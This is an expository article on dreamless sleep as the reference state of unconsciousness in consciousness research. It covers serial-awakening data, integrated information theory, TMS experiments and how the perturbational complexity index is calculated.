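# Dreamless sleep as the standard of unconsciousness in consciousness science

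## How the contrastive method works and why it uses dreamless sleep

In consciousness science, dreamless sleep is the standard example of unconsciousness. Researchers compare the brains of dreamless sleepers with those of people who are awake or dreaming, and take the difference as evidence of what consciousness depends on. They have also used dreamless sleepers to test theories of consciousness and to calibrate instruments for detecting it in patients who cannot speak. This work assumes that a dreamless sleeper experiences nothing, but some philosophers and sleep scientists now doubt that this is always true.

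"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience of any kind, such as a pain, a colour, a thought or a mood. The usual definition, from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, is that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Dreams count as conscious by this definition, even though a dreamer is unaware of the bedroom and will not answer questions. Researchers call this condition disconnected consciousness. Because it occurs, a sleeper's failure to respond does not show that the sleeper is experiencing nothing.

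Two well-known definitions of consciousness refer to dreamless sleep. Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who proposed integrated information theory, wrote in 2008 that everyone already knows consciousness as "what vanishes every night when we fall into a dreamless sleep" and returns with waking or dreaming. The philosopher John Searle had written in *Consciousness* (2000) that it "begins when we wake in the morning from a dreamless sleep" and lasts until the next sleep, a coma or death. Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues point out in *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) that such appeals to absence are not unusual in the field. In *Does Consciousness Disappear in Dreamless Sleep?* (2016), Windt, Nielsen and Thompson called the underlying assumption the "default view", which holds that experience in sleep consists mainly or only of dreaming and that phenomenal consciousness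 fades or disappears when dreaming stops. Tononi had been more guarded in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), where he described the loss of consciousness in sleep as "relative, rather than absolute" and wrote that awakenings without a dream report suggest only "a marked reduction".

### Comparing contents and comparing states

No instrument measures experience directly, so researchers work by comparison. The contrastive method goes back to Baars (1988), a book in which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed to constrain theories of consciousness by setting well-established conscious phenomena beside closely comparable unconscious ones. The closeness matters. If two conditions are alike in everything except consciousness, then whatever differs in the brain is a candidate for what consciousness depends on. Bachmann and Hudetz (2014), in *It is time to combine the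 two main traditions in the research*, write the method as a subtraction:

NCC = C − U

The contrastive method compares the brain activity of a person who is conscious with that of a person who is not. The difference is meant to reveal the neural correlates of consciousness (NCC), the smallest set of brain processes sufficient for an experience. In practice, the difference rarely contains only the NCC. It can also include processes that prepare for an experience and processes that follow from it, such as remembering it or getting ready to report it.

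Most experiments on perception compare conscious and unconscious contents while the participant stays awake. The same stimulus appears on every trial, but the participant consciously perceives it only on some. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings from inside the human skull, lists techniques for doing this. In backward masking, a second image follows a picture so quickly that the viewer never sees the picture. In binocular rivalry, each eye receives a different image and the viewer sees only one at a time. Baars, Ramsoy and Laureys (2003), in *Brain, conscious experience and the observing self*, describe a typical result from Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues. Words that the viewer did not see still activated the regions of visual cortex that process words, but the same words, when seen, also caused widespread activity in frontal and parietal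 regions.

The participant in such an experiment is conscious on every trial, whether or not a word is visible. Whatever the brain needs to be conscious at all is therefore present in both conditions, and subtracting one from the other removes it. To find it, researchers have to compare a person who is conscious with a person who is not conscious of anything.

Baars and colleagues compared resting wakefulness with four conditions that they classed as unconscious: deep sleep, general anaesthesia, coma or the vegetative state, and epileptic loss of consciousness. These conditions have very different causes, but in all four, slow, synchronised waves replaced fast, irregular activity, metabolism fell in frontal and parietal cortex, and distant brain regions influenced one another less.

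Comparisons of states and comparisons of contents do not always agree. In *Spontaneous thoughts and experiences across wakefulness and sleep*, Boulakis, Demertzi and colleagues discuss an analysis by Pérez and colleagues of the electroencephalogram (EEG, the electrical activity recorded at the scalp). Several EEG measures, including complexity, were higher in wakefulness than in sleep without rapid eye movements, as one would expect of a marker, a measurable property that serves as evidence of consciousness. But the same measures were lower when participants saw a stimulus than when they missed it. The effects of content were much smaller than the effects of state, so this reversal does not discredit the measures. However, it does mean that researchers cannot validate a marker of conscious states by showing people masked pictures, and need to study people who are unconscious.

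Comparing states of consciousness requires a reference state, a condition whose conscious or unconscious status researchers treat as known. In a masking experiment, the participant is fully awake and can report a moment later that no word was visible. In a comparison of states, the person presumed unconscious cannot report anything at the time, so the researcher has to supply the label "unconscious". Suppose that label is wrong and the sleepers had some faint experience. The brain activity behind that experience would also be present in the waking condition, so it would cancel when the researcher subtracted sleeping activity from waking activity. The subtraction would leave the activity that makes an experience rich, connected to the surroundings, or easy to remember, and the researcher would mistake it for the basis of consciousness itself.

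Baars and colleagues conceded in a footnote that it is hard to prove a complete absence of consciousness in any of these states, and that people report some mental activity even from slow-wave sleep. They argued that an absolute zero point is unnecessary for most purposes, because deep sleep is plainly much less conscious than full waking. That is a fair answer for studying how the brain changes as consciousness declines, but it does not help someone who wants to know what the brain needs for any experience at all, or where on a scale consciousness ends.

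### What sleep offers an experimenter

Of the four conditions that Baars and colleagues compared, sleep is by far the easiest to study. Coma follows injury or poisoning, so a comatose brain differs from a healthy one in many ways besides consciousness. Anaesthetics have effects besides removing consciousness. Healthy people sleep every night without a drug, and a sound can wake them within seconds, so researchers can compare the same person asleep and awake many times. Most importantly, they can wake the sleeper and ask whether he or she was experiencing anything.

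Sleep researchers divide sleep into stages according to the EEG, eye movements and muscle tension. *A dream EEG and mentation database* (Wong, Herzog and colleagues, 2025) gives the current criteria. In rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, the EEG has low voltage and resembles that of wakefulness, the eyes dart and the muscles are limp. The rest is non-REM (NREM) sleep, which has three stages. N1 is the drift into sleep, when the EEG slows and the eyes roll slowly. N2 has sleep spindles (brief bursts at 12 to 16 cycles per second) and K-complexes (isolated large waves). In N3, the deepest stage, trains of large slow waves at 0.5 to 4 cycles per second dominate the EEG.

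None of these criteria cover experience, so researchers study it through serial awakening, in which they wake a sleeper many times a night and ask each time what was going on just before. Siclari, LaRocque and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing sleep consciousness within subjects using a serial awakening paradigm*, developed a widely used version with seven healthy volunteers over 44 nights. A 1.5-second tone sounded every 15 to 30 minutes, about 18 times a night, whatever the stage of sleep. Over an intercom, the experimenter then asked for the last thing going through the volunteer's mind before the tone. Any mental activity counted, including thoughts and emotions as well as dreams. The volunteers had practised at home for two weeks beforehand.

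The experimenters sorted the answers into three categories. Volunteers either described an experience (experience with recalled content), were sure they had experienced something but couldn't say what (experience without recalled content, which some researchers call a "white dream"), or said there had been nothing (no experience). Across all stages, including some questionings during wakefulness, 45% of answers were reports of experience with recalled content, 33% of experience without recalled content, and 22% of no experience. The recent study *Multisensory integration in peripersonal space indexes consciousness states in sleep and disorders* still uses these categories.

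The no-experience report matters most for a reference state, but it is ambiguous. According to Wong and colleagues, it can mean either that the sleeper was unconscious or that the sleeper had an experience but does not recall it. *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet*, a commentary on later work with serial awakening, notes that something seen during the day can bring back a dream that the dreamer could not recall in the morning. When a volunteer reported no experience, Siclari and colleagues also ended the interview and let the volunteer go back to sleep, without asking what the "nothing" had been like. Some of these sleepers may have had a minimal experience, such as a bare sense of being present or of time passing. *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure* discusses this possibility.

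How often sleepers report an experience also depends on how they are woken. Stucky (2025), in *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!*, reviewed 69 awakening studies published since 2000 and found that sleepers recalled content about 10 percentage points more often when someone called their name than when an alarm went off. In NREM sleep the difference was about 20 points. The method of waking cannot change whether the sleeper had an experience beforehand, and Stucky concludes that many sleepers who report nothing have forgotten a dream. The comparison is between studies that also differ in other ways, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

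### "Dreamless", "NREM" and "N3" are different categories

Researchers often use "dreamless", "NREM" and "N3" as if they referred to the same periods of sleep, although "dreamless" describes what a sleeper experiences and the other two describe what electrodes record. Windt and colleagues note that "dreamless sleep" is still a common synonym for deep sleep.

The habit has a history, which Stucky traces. After the discovery of REM sleep in the early 1950s, a large study obtained dream reports from 80% of awakenings in REM sleep and only 7% in NREM sleep, and it seemed that a sleep recording could show when a person was dreaming. Then the psychologist David Foulkes stopped asking sleepers what they had been dreaming and asked what had been going through their minds. Experiences turned up in as many as 70% of awakenings from NREM sleep. (The wording seems to matter less today: Stucky found no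 significant difference between the two questions in the studies since 2000.)

Recent figures for each stage look like this.

| Stage | Recalled content, Siclari and colleagues | Recalled content, Stucky | Experience without recalled content, Stucky | No experience, Stucky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 77% | 85% | 10% | 2% |
| N2 | 42% | 53% | 22% | 36% |
| N3 | 23% | 51% | 29% | 21% |
| REM | 82% | 83% | 7% | 13% |

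Stucky's columns are averages over different sets of studies (all 69 recorded recalled content, but only 22 recorded the other two categories), so the rows do not add up to exactly 100%. Even so, the averages are hard to reconcile with the idea that N3 is a state of unconsciousness. People reported an experience with content after about half of awakenings from N3, and reported no experience after only about a fifth. Conversely, REM sleep is sometimes dreamless.

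Researchers have not settled whether experience is less common in N3 than in N2. Siclari and colleagues found content about half as often in N3 as in N2, though the rate in N3 ranged from 0% to 48% across their seven volunteers. Wong and colleagues pooled 2,643 awakenings from 20 datasets and found that the odds of having an experience rather than none fell as NREM sleep deepened. Stucky found no significant difference between N2 and N3, either across the published studies or person by person in the same database, but warns that researchers have sampled N3 less often, which makes a real difference easier to miss.

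The meaning of "dreamless" depends on how a researcher defines dreaming. Windt and colleagues reserve "dream" for an immersive experience, the sense of being present in a hallucinated world. By this definition, a sleeper who experiences only a single static image or a passing thought is dreamless but conscious. Wong and colleagues call any experience recalled from sleep a dream, so for them the same sleeper is dreaming.

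These differences affect how researchers label their data. The first analysis in *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia* uses NREM sleep as the unconscious condition because sleepers report unconsciousness in 58% of awakenings from N2 and 77% from N3. Subtracting the 42% and 23% of Siclari and colleagues from 100% gives exactly these figures, so they seem to include people who said they had been experiencing something but had forgotten what it was. The analysis therefore counts all NREM sleep as unconscious on the basis of a majority that appears inflated. The study also compares conscious with unconscious reports within NREM sleep, which is a stricter test.

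### Three uses of dreamless sleep

Researchers ask dreamless sleep to do three jobs, and a mistake about it would do different damage in each.

Tononi and Searle use dreamless sleep to specify what the word "consciousness" means. If dreamless sleep is only an illustration, it matters little if some dreamless sleepers turn out to be conscious. Searle also defines consciousness positively, as inner, qualitative, subjective states of sentience or awareness. That definition would still hold, and a car or a brick could serve as the example of absence instead. But if consciousness is strictly defined as whatever disappears in dreamless sleep, then no experience in dreamless sleep could count as conscious, and the definition would settle an empirical question.

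Researchers can also use dreamless sleep to test a theory of consciousness. If a theory identifies consciousness with some property of the brain, it predicts that the property will decline when consciousness does. Finding that decline in dreamless sleepers supports the theory only if they had lost consciousness, and the evidence for that must come from outside the theory. The philosopher Evan Thompson makes this objection to integrated information theory in *Why have neuroscientists thought that consciousness disappears during dreamless sleep?* He argues that the theory has serious limitations as an account of phenomenal consciousness, so it would be a mistake to use it to rule out experience in dreamless sleep. If some of the sleepers were conscious, the decline could be evidence against the theory, or the property might track only how rich an experience is.

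The third use is calibration, which means measuring a marker in reference states to establish what its values indicate. The main example is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which measures how hard it is to compress the cortex's response to a magnetic pulse. Calibration depends on the zero point that Baars and colleagues thought dispensable, because a cut-off between conscious and unconscious is only as good as the labels of the people used to set it. A mistake about the sleepers would also have wider effects here than in the other two uses, because clinicians apply PCI to brain-injured patients. Unlike sleepers, many of these patients cannot wake up and contradict the label.

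## Integrated information theory and the loss of consciousness in sleep

Integrated information theory (IIT) holds that consciousness is integrated information, the power that a system as a whole has over its own past and future states, beyond the power of its parts. Tononi published the first version in 2004, partly to explain why consciousness fades in deep sleep although the brain stays active. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) sets out the current version and still lists this fading among the facts a theory must explain. *Consciousness and sleep* (Tononi, Boly and Cirelli, 2024) compares dreaming with dreamless sleep to work out what consciousness depends on and why it vanishes.

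### Differentiation and integration

Tononi begins *An information integration theory of consciousness* with two features of experience. Every experience is one of a vast number a person could have had (differentiation), and it comes as a single whole (integration).

To illustrate differentiation, he compares a person with a photodiode, a simple light sensor. Both face a screen that switches on and off. The photodiode has only two states, so entering one of them yields 1 bit of information. When the person sees light, that experience rules out darkness and also every film frame the screen might have shown. But differentiation is not enough for consciousness. A camera sensor made of a million photodiodes has 2^1,000,000 possible states, yet nobody thinks a camera is conscious. Its photodiodes do not influence one another, so each would work as before if someone cut the sensor into a million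 pieces.

Albantakis and colleagues turn these ideas into a calculation. They ask how strongly a system's present state determines its next state, and how much of that influence disappears when random noise replaces the signals between its parts. For a given cut, the integrated information is

φ = p × log₂(p / p′)

Here p is the probability that the present state leads to the next state it most strongly specifies, and p′ is the same probability after the cut. The unit is the intrinsic bit (ibit).

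A system of two units, each either on or off, is enough to show how this works. Suppose that each unit copies what the other did a moment ago. The present state then fixes the next one, so p = 1. If noise replaces both connections, each unit has an even chance of being on, p′ falls to 1/4, and φ = log₂ 4 = 2 ibits. (Cutting only one connection costs 1 ibit. The theory compares cuts by the loss per connection, and when two cuts tie, as here, it takes the larger total.)

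If each unit instead copies its own state, the pair still has four possible states and still behaves predictably, but no signal passes between the units, so the cut changes nothing and φ = 0. Like the camera, the pair has differentiation but no integration. If the units exchange signals but both switch off regardless of the signal they receive, the next state is certain, but it would have been the same from any starting point. The cut again changes nothing and φ = 0, this time because the system lacks differentiation.

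The full theory also applies a similar calculation to the past, to measure how far the present state depends on a particular earlier one, and keeps the smaller of the two results. The next step is to find the cut through the system that makes the least difference relative to the cut's size. The value for that cut is the system's integrated information, φs. Many overlapping groups of units may have a positive φs, but only the group with the highest value, which Albantakis and colleagues call a complex, counts as conscious.

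A second quantity, Φ ("big phi"), measures how much consciousness a complex has. It is the sum of the integrated information of all the cause-effect links that subsets of the complex specify, and of the overlaps among those links. The pattern of links is meant to account for what the experience is like. In one example, six units in a ring, each copying the one before, have a φs of 1.74 ibits but a Φ of only 7.65. Six units with more varied connections have a Φ of 6,747.

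### From slow waves to a smaller repertoire

IIT's account of deep sleep starts with individual neurons. In slow-wave sleep, the brain releases less of the chemicals that keep cortical neurons ready to fire. The neurons then alternate about once a second between ON-periods, when they fire nearly as much as in wakefulness, and OFF-periods, when they are silent for hundreds of milliseconds. When many neurons do this together, the EEG shows slow waves. The alternation results from bistability, the tendency of neurons to fall silent soon after becoming active, whatever activated them.

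Bistability interferes with integration by interrupting chains of cause and effect. In wakefulness, a signal from one cortical area can change the activity of a second area, which then affects other areas and the first in specific ways. In slow-wave sleep, the second area responds briefly and goes quiet. When it starts firing again, its activity no longer depends on the signal. The nerve fibres between the areas are intact, but Albantakis and colleagues suggest that the connections may become causally ineffective, creating a "fault line" along which the system splits.

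Bistability also reduces differentiation. In 2004 Tononi described a computer simulation of part of the visual cortex and thalamus. Different disturbances produced different responses in its waking mode, but in its sleeping mode any disturbance pushed the whole network into either general firing or general silence. The sleeping network's response therefore gave almost no information about what had caused it, much like the response of the two units that always switch off.

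Natural sleep is less uniform than the simulation. According to *Consciousness and sleep*, most OFF-periods in natural sleep affect only part of the cortex at a time. The review links the absence of consciousness to bistability in the posterior and central cortex, and the difficulty of waking a sleeper to bistability further forward. IIT can accommodate dreams in NREM sleep because slow waves in one part of the brain need not stop experience that depends on another.

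Tononi rejected the explanation that consciousness fades because the cortex becomes less active, since average firing rates in slow-wave sleep are similar to those of quiet wakefulness. IIT also gives a more general reason to reject it, which is that a silent neuron still contributes to experience if it could have fired, but not if it was unable to fire. Albantakis and colleagues demonstrate this with a network of five units. Φ was 10.79 with a certain unit on and somewhat higher with it off, but fell to 3.31 when they disabled the unit so that it could no longer switch on. A neuron in an OFF-period is, at least temporarily, closer to the disabled unit than to one that is merely off.

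### The 2005 experiment

The theory implies that a signal should have wide and specific effects in a conscious brain, and only brief or stereotyped ones in an unconscious brain. Passive recording tests this poorly, because two areas may be active together without either affecting the other. Tononi's 2004 paper therefore mentioned studies, then in progress, that stimulated the cortex directly.

Massimini, Ferrarelli and colleagues (2005) published the result in *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep*. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil on the scalp delivers a magnetic pulse of about a millisecond and makes the neurons beneath it fire. A dense array of EEG electrodes recorded the brain's response. The pulses targeted the front part of the right premotor cortex, an area involved in planning movement, according to *Eyes Open on Sleep and Wake*,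 a review of research on neural networks in sleep and waking. Volunteers received the pulses while they rested awake, in stage 1 sleep and in NREM sleep. Because the pulse bypasses the senses, a sleeper's reduced sensitivity to sounds or touch could not explain a difference in the brain's response.

In quiet wakefulness, the first response came at the stimulated site about 15 milliseconds after the pulse, and a sequence of waves then spread to connected areas several centimetres away. In NREM sleep, the first response was stronger but died out quickly and did not spread. *Global field synchronization reveals rapid eye movement sleep*, a later EEG study, describes the response as lasting up to 300 milliseconds in wakefulness and less than 150 in early NREM sleep. The stronger first response rules out the possibility that the sleeping cortex had failed to react to the pulse.

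Massimini and colleagues found that activity clearly spreads less in NREM sleep than in wakefulness. They concluded that the fading of consciousness in certain stages of sleep "may be related to" this breakdown in connectivity. They assumed that the sleepers' consciousness had faded, and began by asking why this happens while the brain remains active. *Breakdown in cortical effective connectivity during midazolam-induced loss of consciousness* (2010), a follow-up that used a sedative, describes early NREM sleep as a time when people "may report little or no conscious content" if woken. Such reports do not establish what a particular volunteer was experiencing when the pulse arrived.

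Later work with REM sleep helps separate consciousness from wakefulness. In REM sleep, when people usually dream, the response to TMS was wider and longer than in early NREM sleep, which suggests that sleep alone does not stop it from spreading. But the response was still more local than in wakefulness. If the spread of activity were a straightforward measure of consciousness, vivid dreamers would be less conscious than people resting with their eyes open. That may be true, but the spread could also depend partly on something else that changes in sleep.

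Even if the sleepers were unconscious, the result does not support IIT alone. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, point out that the result fits weaker versions of the theory, which treat integration and differentiation as correlates of consciousness in the brain without identifying consciousness with Φ. They add that it arguably also fits rival accounts such as global neuronal workspace theory, which explains consciousness by the broadcasting of information across the brain.

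### Integrated information in sleeping rodents

A more direct test is to calculate Φ itself, which Onoda (2026) did for small sets of neurons in *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep*, using existing recordings from the visual cortex of 19 mice and the frontal cortex of 11 rats. The number of possible states grows too fast with the number of neurons to calculate Φ from individual neurons, so Onoda sorted them into four groups. A group counted as "on" if any of its neurons fired within a short time window, which gave the system 16 possible states.

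In the mouse visual cortex, Φ was highest with windows of about 50 milliseconds, and at that scale it was lower in NREM sleep than in wakefulness. It fell sharply when an OFF-period began and rose again when the OFF-period ended. IIT predicts this pattern, but some other results are harder to fit to the theory. Neurons also fired less in NREM sleep, and after Onoda randomly removed spikes to equalise the firing rates, the difference in Φ between wakefulness and NREM sleep was no longer significant. In REM sleep, Φ remained significantly below its waking value, although IIT predicts that consciousness returns in that stage. A defender of IIT could answer that the primary visual cortex may lie outside the complex that supports experience, as Tononi suggested in 2004. But then the fall in Φ in the same area during NREM sleep would not be evidence about consciousness either.

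Results from the frontal cortex supported IIT somewhat better. With time windows of 200 to 300 milliseconds, Φ was lower in NREM sleep than in wakefulness or REM sleep, even at equal firing rates, though the difference from wakefulness was statistically weak. With windows shorter than 100 milliseconds, Φ was higher in NREM sleep than in the other two states. When scales conflict like this, IIT's rule is to use the one with the highest Φ. Applying this rule properly would require searching every possible grouping of neurons as well as every time window.

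Onoda's calculation also differs from IIT 4.0, which defines cause and effect by intervention. An experimenter would put the system into each of its possible states and see what follows. Onoda instead estimated the probabilities from spontaneous transitions, so two groups of neurons that receive the same input from elsewhere can appear to influence each other. As with the human volunteers, the claim that consciousness was lost is based on the stage of sleep, since a mouse cannot report its experience.

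### Does IIT need sleepers to be unconscious?

The foundations of IIT do not depend on dreamless sleep being unconscious. The theory starts from axioms, properties that Albantakis and colleagues consider true of every conceivable experience. The axioms are that experience exists, and that each experience exists for the one who has it, is specific and unitary, and has definite borders and an inner structure. From these, they infer what a physical system must be like to support experience. They illustrate the axioms with someone who wakes from dreamless sleep and sees a white wall, a bed and his or her own body. The example depends only on what the person experiences once awake, so it would work equally well if the person had been dreaming before waking.

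An experience during dreamless sleep could still count against an axiom if it lacked one of the listed properties. Albantakis and colleagues use altered states in this way when they deny that time, space or a sense of self is essential to experience, partly because people reach states without them through dreaming, meditation or drugs. The axiom most at risk is structure. As Barrett and colleagues explain it, IIT allows an experience with a single component but not one with none. A sleeper with a bare sense of being present would be compatible with the theory if that sense counts as one component, but it is hard to see how a sleeper's report could settle whether it does.

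The empirical case for IIT is more vulnerable to mistakes about who is unconscious. Some of the evidence doesn't involve sleep. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, yet damage to it has little effect on consciousness. IIT explains this by the cerebellum's division into modules that barely interact. But the evidence that the *same* brain loses integrated information when it loses consciousness comes from sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury, and it depends on researchers' labelling of these states as conscious or unconscious. If the sleepers in the 2005 experiment had faint experiences, the experiment would show that integration declines as experience becomes poorer, which IIT also predicts. A rich experience in a thoroughly bistable cortex would contradict the theory.

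### Zero consciousness or very little

*Consciousness and sleep* calls dreamless sleep "the paradigm of unconsciousness" and equates unconsciousness with "non-being". When a sleeper reports having had no experience, however, the review concludes only that consciousness was "absent or at least greatly reduced". The mathematics of IIT allows for either absent or reduced consciousness.

One possibility is that the sleeper's complex breaks up. Albantakis and colleagues describe six units arranged in three pairs, connected strongly within pairs and weakly between them. Although signals pass between the pairs, each pair is more integrated than the six units together, so the system contains three small complexes and no large one. If bistability divided the cortex in this way, the large complex that supports a person's waking experience would disappear and the sleeper would experience nothing, even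 if the brain as a whole kept some integrated information.

According to IIT, some consciousness would remain inside the sleeper's head. The theory implies that all matter belongs to one complex or another, most of them minute. Barrett and colleagues describe these as "micro forms of consciousness" and suggest that people who find this implausible could call them proto-consciousness. None of them would be the sleeper's own experience, so they do not make the sleeper conscious.

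The main complex might instead shrink without breaking up. In one of Tononi's 2004 simulations, a group of elements representing the auditory cortex was so deeply deactivated that it dropped out of the main complex, yet Φ, as the theory then measured it, fell only from 61 to 57 bits. A sleeper whose complex had lost many such areas might keep a poor but continuous experience. As a third possibility, Tononi suggested that slow-wave sleep resembles very short fragments of a film separated by unconscious blanks. The sleeper would then be briefly conscious again and again, with little to report on waking.

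Nobody can currently calculate which of these happens in N3. Barrett and colleagues argue that Φ is not even well defined for a brain. The formulas require a system whose next state depends only on its present one, but brain activity, at the scales researchers usually model, also depends on its earlier history. For the same reason, they regard the perturbational complexity index as a practical stand-in for Φ rather than an approximation, which would require Φ to be well defined. IIT predicts that deep sleep involves less consciousness than wakefulness, but it does not currently provide a value of Φ that could be compared with zero.

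### Pure presence

Some experienced meditators report a state that researchers call "pure presence", a vivid awareness without thoughts, perceived objects or a sense of self. They describe vastness and silence. They cannot signal the state while it lasts, so they report it afterwards, as sleepers report dreams. Recordings have linked it to a widespread reduction in activity in the cortex and thalamus.

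IIT distinguishes this state from dreamless sleep, which it resembles, by what the silent neurons could do, just as it distinguishes the unit that was off from the unit that was disabled. Albantakis and colleagues argue that an inactive cortex that is still "in working order" can support a highly structured experience, such as empty space or pure presence. Its neurons are quiet, but each would respond if stimulated, so they still constrain one another's possible states. In deep sleep, bistability prevents neurons from responding in a sustained and specific way.

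IIT's proponents also appeal to reports. According to *Consciousness and sleep*, careful questioning of experienced subjects, including long-term meditators, shows that a report of no experience is quite different from a "blank" report, which describes a sense of presence with no content. Both differ from a white dream. This is good evidence that trained people can tell the three apart. It is weaker evidence that ordinary volunteers can, because someone who says "nothing" when a tone sounds during the night may never have learned to look for a sense of presence.

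Researchers sympathetic to IIT disagree about how much consciousness such a state involves. Albantakis and colleagues hold that an inactive cortex can have a large Φ, and they describe the resulting experience as highly structured. Barrett and colleagues consider a grid of inactive logic gates, whose Φ grows without limit as the grid gets larger. They argue that its experience would still be minimal, because it would consist of an empty spatial field that never changes. They think a high Φ does not simply mean more consciousness, and that a fuller description would also cover how much the contents vary and how complex they are.

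The disagreement matters for sleep because an experience can have minimal content without having a low Φ. If a sleeper experienced something like pure presence, IIT would predict a quiet cortex that was still ready to respond, so the response to a magnetic pulse should spread beyond the stimulated area. If the response died out locally while the sleeper had a vivid sense of presence, the result would be difficult to reconcile with IIT.

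### Thompson's objection

Thompson doubts that a breakdown of communication across the cortex shows a loss of consciousness. Neuroscientists usually treat a conscious content as one that a person can report, and to report something the person has to attend to it, hold it in working memory and use it to guide speech. These abilities require distant parts of the brain to work together. When a content is available for such uses, philosophers call this access consciousness, and some of them think that phenomenal consciousness can occur without it. If so, the loss of large-scale integration in deep sleep might remove only the sleeper's ability to notice, remember and report an experience, while some subtler form of experience continued. Thompson points out that the Indian traditions of Yoga and Vedānta have long held that this happens and that meditative training can make such experience accessible.

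Thompson also argues that integrated information is not sufficient for consciousness, because simple devices such as photodiodes have a little of it and complex computers may have a great deal. IIT's proponents accept a version of the first claim but deny the second, because they think the physical organisation of digital computers rules out anything like human experience. The point about access is harder for them to answer because it does not depend on intuitions about machines.

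IIT's proponents can reply that the theory bases the need for integration on the unity of experience, not on attention, memory or report. They agree with Thompson that experience can occur without access, and they cite dreams, in which people are vividly conscious but reflect poorly and forget most of what happens. Pure presence is another example. On their view, even an experience that nobody could report would be a single experience belonging to one subject, so the system supporting it would have to be integrated.

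This reply works only for someone who accepts the step from a unified experience to an integrated physical system, and Albantakis and colleagues themselves present that step as an inference to a good explanation. The reply also leaves open how large the system has to be. The 2005 experiment showed that activity stopped spreading over distances of centimetres, but IIT sets no minimum size for a complex, so a simple experience might survive in a smaller patch of cortex that remained integrated while its long-range connections failed. Onoda's recordings come from local circuits, where Φ was also lower in NREM sleep but did not disappear. In the visual cortex, the lower firing rate may account for the fall.

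## How the perturbational complexity index was built from wakefulness and deep sleep

The 2005 experiment showed that the cortex's response to a magnetic pulse spreads in wakefulness and stays local in NREM sleep, but it did not reduce the response to a single number. To tell whether an unresponsive patient is conscious, a doctor needs a measurement that means the same thing in different people. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues, including Tononi and Massimini, proposed the perturbational complexity index (PCI) for this purpose in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (2013). They tested it on 208 recordings from 52 people who were awake, asleep, anaesthetised or brain-injured.

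The index follows integrated information theory by combining integration and differentiation in one number. Earlier measures usually tracked only one, and some worked poorly for individuals. For example, the bispectral index, a commercial EEG-based measure, varies widely between people and between anaesthetics and does not reliably separate conscious from unconscious patients with brain injuries.

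### From a magnetic pulse to a matrix

In a recording session, researchers deliver roughly 150 to 250 magnetic pulses to one site on the cortex while 60 electrodes record the EEG. They line up the recordings at the moment of each pulse and average them. Brain activity unrelated to the pulse differs from one trial to the next, so most of it cancels out. This leaves the brain's typical response to the pulse, and PCI uses the first 300 milliseconds of it.

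Each electrode picks up currents from a wide area, so the researchers next estimate where in the cortex the currents arose. Many arrangements of currents could produce the same voltages on the scalp, and the researchers choose among them with a standard method that favours the weakest currents able to explain the recording. They model the head as three nested spheres.

They then test whether the current at each cortical source and moment is stronger than chance variation would explain, and write 1 if it is and 0 if not. The result is a matrix with a row for each source and a column for each moment. They sort the rows by each source's total activity.

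Random noise is harder to compress than anything else, so a complexity measure applied directly to the EEG could give a high score to electrical static. Averaging and testing for significance remove most of the activity that the pulse did not cause. Casali and colleagues argue that PCI therefore reflects cause and effect within the brain, with little contribution from muscle activity or from separate areas that merely receive the same input.

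### Compressing the matrix

The researchers treat the matrix as one long string of zeros and ones and measure how repetitive it is, using a method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. The method scans the string from left to right and cuts off a piece as soon as that piece is a sequence that has not occurred before. A more repetitive string is cut into fewer pieces.

Here are two strings of 16 digits, each with eight zeros and eight ones, and the pieces into which they divide:

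```
0101010101010101   →   0 | 1 | 01010101010101
0110001011100011   →   0 | 1 | 10 | 001 | 0111 | 00011
```

In the upper string, every digit after the opening 0 and 1 repeats the digit two places earlier. The remaining fourteen digits can therefore be copied as a single piece, so the count is 3. New sequences keep appearing in the lower string, so its count is 6. For example, the piece 0111 ends where it does because 011 has already occurred, at the start of the string, but 0111 has not.

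The raw count is not yet a fair comparison. A longer string tends to have more pieces, and a string with very few ones tends to have fewer, whatever its pattern. Casali and colleagues therefore divide the count by the number of pieces that a random string of the same length and the same proportion of ones would have. For very long strings, that number approaches L × H / log₂ L, which gives

PCI = (c × log₂ L) / (L × H)

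Here c is the number of pieces and L is the number of entries in the matrix. H is the source entropy, which depends on the fraction p of entries that are ones:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H equals 1 when half the entries are ones, and it falls towards 0 as ones become rare.

Both strings above have L = 16, log₂ L = 4 and H = 1. The repetitive string scores 3 × 4 / 16 = 0.75 and the irregular one scores 6 × 4 / 16 = 1.5. Neither score makes sense on the PCI scale, where a maximally complex response should score 1, because the normalisation holds only for strings much longer than 16 digits. If the repetitive string continued for a million digits, it would still have only three pieces and score about 0.00006, while a random string of that length would score close to 1.

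EBRAINS's public notebook *Lempel Ziv Perturbational Complexity Index* lets anyone run the calculation step by step, starting from cortical currents that the user has already estimated. Its demonstration compares wakefulness with sleep.

### Two ways to get a low score

PCI can be low both when a pulse activates a small area of cortex and when it activates much of the cortex, as results from one volunteer in the 2013 study show. When this person was awake, a pulse of 90 volts per metre (the strength of the electric field at the cortex) set off a chain of responses in many areas at different times, and PCI was 0.51. In NREM sleep, a pulse of the same strength produced a brief response near the stimulated site, and PCI was 0.21. A pulse of 160 volts per metre in NREM sleep activated much of the cortex for a few hundred milliseconds, but PCI was only 0.23.

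The local response scored low because its ones were bunched together. The source entropy, H, already corrects for how few there are. If only 5% of the entries are ones, H is about 0.29, compared with 1 when half are ones, so the count is divided by a proportionally smaller number. If those few ones were scattered at random, the score would still be near 1. But a local response confines them to a few rows and a short time, and the rest of the matrix is all zeros, which compress to almost nothing.

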